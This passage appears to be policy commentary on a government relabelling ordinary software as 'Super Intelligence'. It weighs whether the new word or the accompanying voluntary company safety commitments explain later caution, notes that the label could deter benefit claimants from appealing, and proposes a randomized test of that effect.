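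The word changed and the law didn't, but this isn't a clean natural experiment because much else changed at the same time. On the same day, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and in December six of them agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The dates are consistent with the grander word having made everyone more careful, but it is at least as likely that the government's interest in powerful AI led to both the word and the commitments.

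The new term may confuse people even if it persuades nobody. Most people who write about AI, including OpenAI's leaders, reserve "superintelligence" for minds far beyond the human level, but in a federal document it now covers ordinary software. A family that reads that Super Intelligence has assessed its claim for benefits may be too impressed to appeal, even though the program may be no more capable than last year's. An agency could test this at little cost by sending two random groups the same notice, one with the old term and one with the new, and comparing how many people appeal.
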